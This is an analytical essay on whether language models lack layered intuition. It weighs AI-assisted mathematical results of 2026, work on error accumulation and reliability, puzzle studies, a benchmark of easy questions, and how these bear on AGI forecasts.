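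The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, and each pair involves two points, so there are about $2n$ such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit gives more. Since $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, a point well inside the original grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, so making that distance the unit gives about $8n$ pairs. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but only slightly more. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\delta > 0$, the number of pairs is below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large enough.

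OpenAI's model proved him wrong in May 2026. It produced the construction and the argument, working on a problem posed by people and mostly with tools they had developed. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Williams describes it as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. The earlier comparison with Lunt's "deep thinking" needs some qualification. The model's use of algebraic number theory was a surprise, but geometers already had a reason to look in that direction, because sums of two squares are number theory too. The idea was a new way to solve this problem, but it used concepts that mathematicians already had.

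**The Jacobian conjecture.** This is about functions that turn one list of $n$ numbers into another using only polynomials. One example is

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y)$$

It is easy to reverse, since $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2, v)$ recovers the original numbers. Any function of this kind has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches or shrinks small regions. In the example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture, from 1939, was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial function reverses the first.

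By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which also disproves it in every higher dimension. Checking the counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The space of possible polynomials is so large that something must have guided the choice. The counterexample is a particular object that can be stated without any new concept. Mathematicians such as Tao then explained how it works, and a new concept might eventually come from that explanation.

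**The Riemann hypothesis.** People contributed more to the search itself in this case. Besides choosing the simplified setting and its analogue, Alpöge had privately planned since his student days to work on the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. When OpenAI published an argument on a related question, he recognised it as Stepanov's method with the multiplicity missing. Claude took over much of the technical work, including parts of the theory of automorphic forms that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered. He says that in some parts of the proof, his own "vague intuition" worked out because of Claude's expertise.

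An earlier attempt by Claude gives some idea of how much the guidance mattered. Anthropic reported that Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis and failed, but found a different result about the zeta function. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the result, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did. So Claude could produce something new without a mathematician choosing the direction, though not what it was asked for. This doesn't show that a model needs a person for the larger problem, because the attempts may have differed in other ways, such as the version of Claude and how long it worked.

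Claude's best-known suggestion was the chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts. In Stepanov's original setting, the multiplicity is of the order of the square root of the size of the number system. If each lift stands in for one unit of multiplicity, then $\sqrt{X}$ lifts is the natural counterpart. Claude had in effect matched a relation in one subject with a relation in another, which is what the relational matching task tests in a much simpler form. As is typical of insights, the reasoning takes only two lines once someone has seen the match, and Alpöge himself asked what else the number could have been. This leaves open whether Claude saw the match at once or worked towards it in writing.

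### Whether the Riemann proof contains new concepts

Williams recounts that Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Joining Stepanov's method to theta lifts looks like a new connection. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

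In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof fall into 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five proofs. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

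Zador acknowledges that the map is rough. It assigns steps to fields automatically, partly by file name, and only two of the five proofs came from AI. Still, it supports the view that the model's breadth was important. No single mathematician knows a dozen fields at research level, and a system that has read the literature of two fields can find a connection between them much more easily.

People have only begun to work out why the proof succeeds. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The original proof has 175,187 files. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide in the style of ordinary number theory that was already 265 pages long after two days. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen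 statements that it doesn't prove, though the computer-checked version does.

Williams reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, comparing it with the model's proof would show how a person and a model reached the same result, and whether Masullo had to invent concepts that the model's proof does not use.

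The results of 2026 are still more than calculation, because a proof can be original without introducing a concept, as most good human papers are. Lunt's prediction about breakthroughs has therefore already failed in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede point out that, for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the insight that made it true. People can now own a proof without grasping that insight, and it is unclear whether the model that found the proof needed to grasp it.

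### Choosing the next step

A defender of premise 3 can still argue, with good reason, that explicit reasoning can't replace intuition altogether because it is made of intuitive steps. Each token in a chain of thought comes from a forward pass, which is the clearest case of machine intuition under the definition used here. The intuitive steps include choosing which lemma to try, which analogy to follow and when to give up.

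The formal results leave out the problem of choosing what to do next. A transformer that imitates a Turing machine never has to choose, since the program fixes every step. Research has no such program, and trying every option is impractical. Ten plausible options at each of thirty steps give $10^{30}$ possible paths, which would take more than ten trillion years to try at a billion paths a second.

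Lunt compares deep thinking to the question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once said that if the two are equal, there would be no special value in "creative leaps". Most experts think they differ. In that case, a transformer with a polynomial number of written steps can check any proof of reasonable length but has no guaranteed way to find one. The same is true of people, so this limit doesn't favour Lunt's argument. A brain can't search $10^{30}$ paths either, consciously or not. When the unconscious mind produces a good idea, it must be using experience to try a small number of promising possibilities, and a trained network can do that too.

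*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) therefore seems to offer a better comparison than Deep Blue when it calls the proof a possible "Move 37" moment for mathematics. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo guided its search with two networks, one that proposed moves without looking ahead and another that evaluated positions. The first network, which had learned from human games, put the chance of a person playing Move 37 at about one in 10,000, but AlphaGo still chose the move after searching further ahead.

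In this case, search depended on intuition and also corrected it. DeepMind measured the contribution of each in AlphaGo Zero, a successor it described in 2017. The network had a rating of 3,055 when playing on intuition alone and 5,185 with search. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. Even a rating of 3,055 is very strong, and the network reached it by learning to predict what the search would choose. Developers can train language models in a similar way on chains of thought that led to correct answers, so a model may later answer immediately what it once had to work out in writing.

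So explicit reasoning cannot replace all intuition, but the argument for a new method also requires that it cannot replace the layered kind. In the cups example, writing removes the layers because each step in following the ball requires at most one swap, and the text holds the depth of the whole problem. If research is like this, a model that writes out its reasoning needs only good first-order judgement about what to try next. If some single steps are themselves deeply layered, as Alpöge's choice of an analogous setting may have been, those steps still require some higher-order intuition. The mathematics of 2026 shows at most that either such steps are rarer than the sceptics thought or current models can already take some of them. The unit distance result is the hardest for sceptics to explain, because the model found the decisive connection itself.

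Two parts of the original claim are easier to defend. The first concerns fields that, unlike Go and mathematics, have no easy way to rule out a bad idea. Models are poor at recognizing when they are wrong, and this would matter much more in those fields.

The second is about concepts. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for what he calls digestion, which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Finding the right proof often means finding the concept that makes a long argument short, which is close to Harth's hardest type of reasoning. In a small step in that direction, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the Riemann proof on 25 November, five days after the announcement. Rubinstein gives its length as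 about 300,000 lines in the readable edition and 76,000 in the compact one, down from 17 million. The shorter version doesn't necessarily contain better ideas, since much of the original may have been repetition, and nobody has yet identified a concept in the new version that mathematicians want to use for something else.

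## Whether scale makes it reliable

The mathematical results of 2026 show that a model can have a decisive idea once, but premise 4 in the argument for a new method is that deep learning can't acquire layered intuition reliably enough to get layered problems right again and again. Scaling optimists, who expect more compute, data and training to supply whatever is missing, reject this premise for three reasons. First, sceptics have a poor record of predicting what neural networks will never do. Second, many failures on layered tasks may come from small error rates that add up. Third, training a model to reason about some problems seems to make it better at others.

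### Predictions that failed

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that as recently as 2020, some people in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". More recently, the ARC-AGI-2 test seemed to prove that AGI needed new ideas, and eighteen months later it was nearly solved.

The best-documented case is a bet about image generators. In June 2022, they could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the elements wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor thought such errors showed that the generators had no real model of the world, and the blogger Scott Alexander bet him $100 that newer ones would overcome the problem within three years. They agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for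 at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) recounts that DALL-E 2 got none of the bet's five image prompts right. Alexander declared victory in September 2022, but outside evaluators gave Google's Imagen only one. DALL-E 3 got two in January 2024, and by Alexander's count a later version of Imagen got three that December. In June 2025, GPT-4o got all five on the first try. Alexander concludes that "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns, and that people and machines therefore differ in degree.

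In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that a prompt about a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven was too hard for it. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

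These episodes are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that no network will ever do a particular task, but they are weaker evidence about reliability. A model that got nine images out of ten wrong could still have won the bet, and adding three and five is very different from layered intuition. The sample is also biased, because people remember the sceptical predictions that failed most spectacularly.

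### Small errors that add up

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), an interview with two AI researchers, Douglas said that AI agents hadn't taken off because they lacked "nines of reliability". A model gains a nine when its reliability rises from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. If a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^n$.

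| Accuracy per step | 15 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 86% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 90% |

A modest improvement in each step can therefore look like a new ability. A model that fails most 15-step tasks may only need to make fewer mistakes, without any new kind of reasoning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* draws the optimists' conclusion that if these mistakes are the whole problem, there is every reason to expect scaling to solve it.

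The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the task. The last assumption is often too pessimistic. If the model catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors without spoiling anything, its chance of success is

$$\big(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\big)^n$$

At 95% accuracy per step, catching and correcting four out of five errors has the same effect as raising accuracy to 99%. This makes self-assessment especially valuable in long tasks.

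Retrying helps when a model's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. A vote over several attempts will remove most random slips, but a model that misunderstands something will make the same mistake each time, so the vote will still give the wrong answer.

Douglas later thought that reliability had probably not been the main limit. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he put more weight on missing context and on changes that involve many files. He also predicted that within about a year, agents would do close to a day of a junior software engineer's work. The best agents now often do this.

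### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose length the researchers could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles got longer. Shortly before that point, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't improve their accuracy.

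A small error rate alone would produce a similar collapse, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 discs (127 moves), 36% with 10 discs (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 discs (4,095 moves). So the collapse alone doesn't show that the models couldn't reason, although many readers took it as evidence of that.

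Another of Apple's results is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Even if it solved the Tower of Hanoi only 95% of the time, it got each move right about 99.8% of the time, and at that rate it should have solved the river-crossing puzzle about 98% of the time. The river-crossing moves were evidently harder for it. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

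The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Claude Opus as a co-author with Alex Lawsen. It pointed out that the larger river crossings had no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving them. It also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results partly measured how much a model could write. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could solve the puzzle with 15 discs. Lawsen later explained that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

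Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment more carefully in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once they removed the impossible river crossings, reasoning models solved some of the remaining ones with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could answer in stages. So neither limits on output nor a general inability to reason fully explains the failures.

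Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used error correction to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Without correction, even a 50% chance of success would require fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves. The researchers gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and sampled several answers for each move until one was far enough ahead in a vote. This shows that a system can be far more reliable than the model inside it. But the puzzle can be split into steps that need no memory of earlier ones, and the researchers did the splitting. A layered hunch doesn't come with a list of steps to vote on.

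### Simple tasks that models failed

The argument for transfer is that practice on mathematics and code teaches models habits that work elsewhere, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking the result. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Kaj Sotala, 2025) collects evidence that these habits don't transfer far enough. Its examples are simple tasks that the models of early 2025 failed but should have been able to do, given their other abilities.

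One is a sliding puzzle on a 3-by-3 grid with six named pieces and three empty squares:

| Start | | | Target | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Leaf | | Snake | Star | Flower |
| Bell | Snake | Star | | Sun | |
| | Flower | | Leaf | | Bell |

The task is to get from the first arrangement to the second in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response included a claim that it had checked its answer several times, but it moved the snake onto a square that the flower already occupied, and pieces vanished from its diagrams. GPT-4.5 produced a 30-move solution labelled optimal.

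The shortest solution has 15 moves, and one can prove this without trying every sequence. Each move shifts one piece by one square. The sun, snake and star must each travel at least two squares, and the leaf, bell and flower at least three, so any solution needs at least 15 moves. Seeing that the distances are enough to prove this is a small example of the kind of insight that sceptics think models lack.

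Claude didn't use a suitable algorithm unprompted. When Sotala first asked how one might solve such puzzles in general, it described one, then wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

Other failures occurred in fiction writing. In one story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, but later in the scene Claude had her touch the object in her pocket. In another, federal agents posed as health inspectors to get into a hospital, even though they had full legal powers. Sotala thinks models often apply a familiar pattern without taking the specific situation into account. Sotala's post quotes Thane Ruthenis, who compares this to filling a shape with ready-made cut-outs instead of colouring it in. Enough cut-outs can match the shape as closely as anyone likes, but Ruthenis thought the method was so inefficient that it might stop improving at about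 the level of GPT-4, a guess that proved far too low.

People who replied to the post soon reported successes with newer models. OpenAI's o4-mini found a valid 15-move solution on the day it came out, while o1 and o3 wrote programs that searched for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search but didn't run it, and answered 23. The difference between intuition and written reasoning was clearer in tic-tac-toe. One commenter had repeatedly beaten o1 with the same fork, a move that threatens to win in two places at once. GPT-5 lost the same way without extended reasoning, but blocked the fork and won when it used extended reasoning.

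Sotala had said in advance that such successes would prove nothing, because developers can train a model on any task once they know about it. Sotala claimed that new failures, equally simple and surprising, would keep turning up. This position is reasonable but hard to refute, since nobody can show that no simple failures remain.

Sotala's original post gave a 70% chance that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. Sotala lowered this to 30% at most in the discussion that followed, after realising that a model could learn some very general habits, such as considering the opposite view or checking whether a scene contradicts anything established earlier. Training could then build the better answers into the model's first attempts.

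Evidence from that period on transfer is mixed. Sotala cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The models largely memorised the puzzles and did poorly on slight variations, but also improved on puzzles they hadn't seen. In chess, one commenter found that o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves and o3 within sixteen, while the older GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, played 24 decent moves before losing track of the board. A few games are weak evidence, but they suggest that practice in reasoning doesn't improve everything.

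Sotala also predicted that models would keep producing little that was new, even as their scores in mathematics and programming rose. The unit distance result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have since contradicted that prediction. Sotala's claim about simple mistakes needs a different kind of test.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

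The researchers, who all work at Google, had each model answer every question six times. From these answers they estimated how often four tries at the same question would all be right. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model gets a question wrong once in six tries, the estimated chance that it would get the question right four times out of four falls from 100% to 33%. The score for a family is the product of the estimates for its four questions, so the model in effect has to be right 16 times out of 16.

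| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

The first two columns of scores are for the highest reasoning effort tested. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Each of the five could correctly answer at least one question in every family. Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on the stricter measure if refusals had counted as correct.

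The results support part of the error-accumulation argument. Gemini 4 Carbon gets all four tries right on 93.8% of individual questions. If its failures were unrelated across a family, it would pass $0.938^4 \approx 77\%$ of families, and the actual figure is only three points higher. Failing one question therefore barely predicts failing closely related ones, which is hard to reconcile with the model lacking the skill altogether.

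But failures on the *same* question are strongly related. GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of questions correctly on one try. If its errors were random, it would get all four of four tries right on about 91% of questions, but it does so on 97.5%. It gets at least one of the four right on just 97.9%. Astra is therefore either right every time or wrong every time on almost every question, so voting across its answers would hardly help. Weaker models make more random errors. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model missed on all six tries.

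Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The models made only 11 errors on the other three variants combined. Checking one model's answer against another's is therefore less useful than it sounds.

The test exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The rate of improvement is more informative, at least among models that weren't used to choose the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54.2% of families, GPT-6.1 Sol 79.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol 86.9%. Most of the questions are private, so training on them is unlikely to explain the gains. The gains may not come from scale alone, since developers also change the design and training of their models.

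Two groups of questions resemble Sotala's examples, those that require following strict instructions and those that require keeping track of objects as they move. Astra passed 98.3% of the families in the wider category that includes the instruction questions and 90.1% in the one that includes the object-tracking questions. Models still sometimes fail as Sotala described. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle.

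### What the exam implies for layered problems

Most of the errors were perceptual and had little to do with layers. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A second AI judge put the total at 72%. People, by contrast, did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found counting objects and reading text in pictures among the easiest tasks. If models mainly lacked higher-order reasoning, one would expect them to struggle more with deduction than with perception.

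However, the exam contains too few layered problems to settle the matter. The researchers planned a category for analogies between relations, but none of its families survived quality control. Only two families test logical deduction, and no category covers nested beliefs. Errors of perception may still matter for layered intuition in daily life, because someone has to notice who glanced at whom before they can sense what one colleague wants another to believe.

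Results at low effort are closer to a test of intuition. At its low setting, Gemini 4 Argon had no reported hidden reasoning. Its accuracy on a single try fell only from 94.1% to 88.7%, but the share of families it passed fell from 76.6% to 56.7%. The loss was concentrated in questions that benefit from working through steps. The share passed fell from 88.9% to 52.8% on reasoning and language but didn't change on vision. Even these results may overstate the model's intuition, since it could still write out steps in its answer.

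So written reasoning makes up for much of the unreliability of Argon's intuition. But Gemini 4 Neon did as well at low effort as at high effort, although it still wrote an average of 787 tokens of reasoning per question. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of only 14 tokens at low effort and kept its score of 88.9% on reasoning and language, but its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 98.3% to 57.2%.

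People also might not do better under the same rules. Four people attempted one question from each family, without calculators or other tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them solved its question. Even after this selection, individual accuracy was 90.8%. Someone with that accuracy on each of a family's four questions, and with independent errors, would get all four right with one try at each only 68% of the time. People's mistakes were mostly slips, such as missing a letter, so they might do much better if they checked their work. But if AGI means matching capable people, it doesn't need to be close to perfectly reliable, and the best models may already be reliable enough on these questions.

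### Stored skill and fluid intelligence

Greenblatt, who ran the tests of two-hop and three-hop questions, has a broader explanation for why models can be both brilliant and unreliable. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems. Greenblatt thinks that current models have a great deal of crystallised intelligence but much less fluid intelligence, and that they compensate with very broad knowledge and many rules of thumb, most of which work only in particular fields.

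In people, knowledge and the ability to learn quickly go together, because nobody has time to learn everything and those who learn quickly end up knowing more. A language model can train for the equivalent of many lifetimes and retain far more than any person. Someone who judges it by its knowledge will therefore overestimate how well it handles something new. Greenblatt also thinks that models are relatively better at adapting within a single task than at learning efficiently over a longer period.

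This view fits Apple's river-crossing result and the familiar-riddle errors in Humanity's First Exam. Oddly, it also implies that training on more examples should supply much of what people call higher-order intuition, because much of that intuition is crystallised. A chess master who sees mate in three is using stored skill, and so is a mathematician who cites a theorem to skip a long argument. If this is right, the weakness will show up in layered problems too new for anyone to have built an intuition for them.

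One objection is that the difference lies in the training data. Models have practised mostly on short tasks, while people who can run a research project have usually completed a few smaller ones first. But people need only a few such examples, and learning from little experience is a large part of what fluid intelligence means. Models may also learn to set themselves practice problems whenever they meet an unfamiliar subject. They could then turn new problems into stored skill quickly enough that the distinction between stored skill and fluid intelligence would matter less.

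The best models score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence that they don't severely lack short-term fluid intelligence, at least when they can write notes. The scores are much weaker evidence about whether models can learn a new field over several months.

### Telling "not yet" from "cannot"

A commenter on Sotala's post observed that a model which can't generalise and a model which does so unreliably look much the same at any one time. The difference would appear over several generations of models. Suppose that $e_t$ is the error rate per layer in generation $t$, and that each generation removes the same fraction of whatever error can be removed:

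$$e_t = e_\infty + (e_0 - e_\infty)\,r^t, \qquad 0 < r < 1$$

Here $e_\infty$ is the error that remains however long progress continues. "Not yet reliable" means $e_\infty$ is close to zero, or at least no higher than in people, and "cannot become reliable" means it is well above that. With a permanent error of 1% per layer and no correction, a model could get at most 86% of 15-layer problems right.

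Existing scores don't show whether the error rate will fall to zero or level off above it. On a single try at Humanity's Last Exam, the error rate was 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.7% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A curve that levels off at 2% fits these figures about as well as one that goes to zero, and the difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Mistakes in the test also limit what it can measure. An audit found that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might be defensible.

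In a 2025 debate, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test in which a small team would build an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it had to check everything three times and cost too much to sell. Arvind Narayanan, who doubted that more compute could solve reliability without new innovations, said such an agent would be "super convincing". Its success would show that enough checking can make a system reliable, but not that the model's intuition had improved.

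A test of higher-order intuition would need problems generated at random, so that no model could have seen them, and each would need a known number of layers that no shortcut could remove. Models would have to answer immediately, and they would attempt each problem several times, along with close variants of it. People would take the same test under a time limit. Even then, it would be hard to say how new the problems were, because nobody has a principled way to tell what is unfamiliar to a system trained on much of what people have written.

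The most telling result for sceptics would be first-order accuracy that kept rising from one generation of models to the next while second-order accuracy stayed flat. Ordinary error rates couldn't explain that, since fewer errors at each step should improve both. Yang and colleagues found something like this in 2024, when larger models got better at the first hop but not the second. Later models improved on two hops and then on three. Nobody seems to have tracked performance on nested beliefs or analogies this way across several generations, with models answering in a single forward pass.

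## What the answer does to AGI forecasts

A forecaster can give a date for AGI without first settling whether deep learning lacks something essential. One estimate assumes that it does, another assumes that it doesn't, and the forecast weights them by how likely each assumption seems. If $q$ is the probability that the obstacle is real, the chance of AGI by a given date is

$$P = (1-q)\,P_{\text{clear}} + q\,P_{\text{blocked}}$$

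Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 60% without the obstacle and 10% with it. Someone who thinks the obstacle is 20% likely to exist gets 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. If they instead think it is 60% likely, their forecast falls to 30%.

New evidence changes the forecast by changing $q$. Suppose the person at 60% learns that a language model has found the decisive idea in a famous mathematical problem. If the obstacle would have made such a result only a fifth as likely, their belief in the obstacle should drop to about 23%, and their forecast rises back to 48%. If it would have made the result half as likely, their belief drops only to 43%, and their forecast rises to 39%. Two people who agree about what a model did can therefore still disagree about what it means for AGI, because they differ on how unlikely the obstacle would have made it.

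### How long a missing method would take to find

The 10% in the example is the chance that someone finds the missing method in time and AGI follows. Sceptics often treat this chance as negligible. Scott Alexander disputes that in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted $T$ years will probably last about $T$ more. In a common version, the chance that it survives another $t$ years is

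$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

This falls to 75% when $t = T/3$. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so it gives a 25% chance of an advance on that scale within about five years.

The same formula gives a 40% chance of an advance as big as the transformer by the end of 2032, six years away. If AGI followed such an advance 60% of the time, the chance of AGI with the obstacle would be 24% instead of 10%. Raising $q$ from 20% to 60% would then lower the forecast only from 53% to 38%.

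The weak point of the Lindy's Law estimate is its starting date. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain of thought, from 2024, and neural networks, from the 1950s. Counting from chain of thought gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within eight months, but counting from neural networks stretches that to more than twenty years. The next big advance might also not supply the ability that sceptics think is missing. Alexander has a separate argument that companies have little reason to gamble on new methods while scaling still works, but that if it stopped working, they would try the proposals they already have, with far more computing power than the inventors of the transformer had.

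That last point means a missing ingredient can bring some dates forward as well as push others back. One commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* thought it mostly widened the range of dates, because a smaller system with the ingredient might compete with much larger ones without it. Greenblatt gave figures for a related case in a comment on an essay from Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. If someone found a method that learned as much from each operation as a person does, the hardware for a vastly superhuman system would already exist.

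### Forecasts that assumed a reasoning gap

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gave no date for AGI when it appeared in June 2024, but it did give probabilities for steps on the way:

| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Language models keep improving on block puzzles and ARC as they grow | 75% |
| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before systems that combine them with other tools | 10% |
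| The next generation reaches 85% with Python and a simple loop | 60% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% |
| The current architecture, with tools, improves until it can do original AI research | 65% |

The essay argued that dangerous AGI was at least one significant breakthrough away if language models had a flaw that neither scale nor tools could fix. By November, its author had changed position. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) cites the research on o1-preview as a reason to think that language models can reason generally and might scale straight to AGI, and to shorten timelines. This is the clearest case of someone revising an AGI forecast because of a reasoning test. The test concerned written reasoning, however, so the revision is little evidence of what a model can do in a single pass.

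In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, from early 2025, Harth put AGI more than ten years away even if progress met no unforeseen obstacle: "Maybe 15 years, I don't know." That implies a date between 2035 and 2040. His standard is high because he thinks AGI must outdo what a smart person can work out in ten years, rather than ten minutes. He guessed that the best models could manage about four dependent steps, but admitted that such numbers were arbitrary. He also acknowledged that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, in which case models could go from four steps to a thousand in two years.

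Something like that jump has happened in reasoning that a computer can check. The Riemann proof contains far more than a thousand dependent steps, even if Alpöge chose the direction. There is much less evidence of a jump in the two harder types, reasoning whose steps are hard to verify and reasoning that requires inventing a concept. Harth's date could still be right, but only if progress in those types is much slower than it has been in mathematics.

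In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI, and guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years. Ruthenis thought the new approach would probably come in the 2030s, though it could in principle come the next day, and expected catastrophe less than a year after it came.

We can now check several of Ruthenis's claims. Ruthenis said that training on problems with checkable answers wouldn't transfer well to other fields, which remains disputed. Ruthenis also predicted that models would probably beat FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 40%. That prediction was consistent with Ruthenis's scepticism, because Ruthenis thought the test wasn't very difficult and that passing it would mean little.

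Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI producing innovations by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The unit distance result contradicts this. He did allow that his other predictions might be invalid if AI "solved" mathematics, which he didn't expect. Mathematics isn't solved, and models still don't choose most of the questions, but the results of 2026 are close enough to that condition that nobody should quote the forecast of 5 to 15 years as though they hadn't happened.

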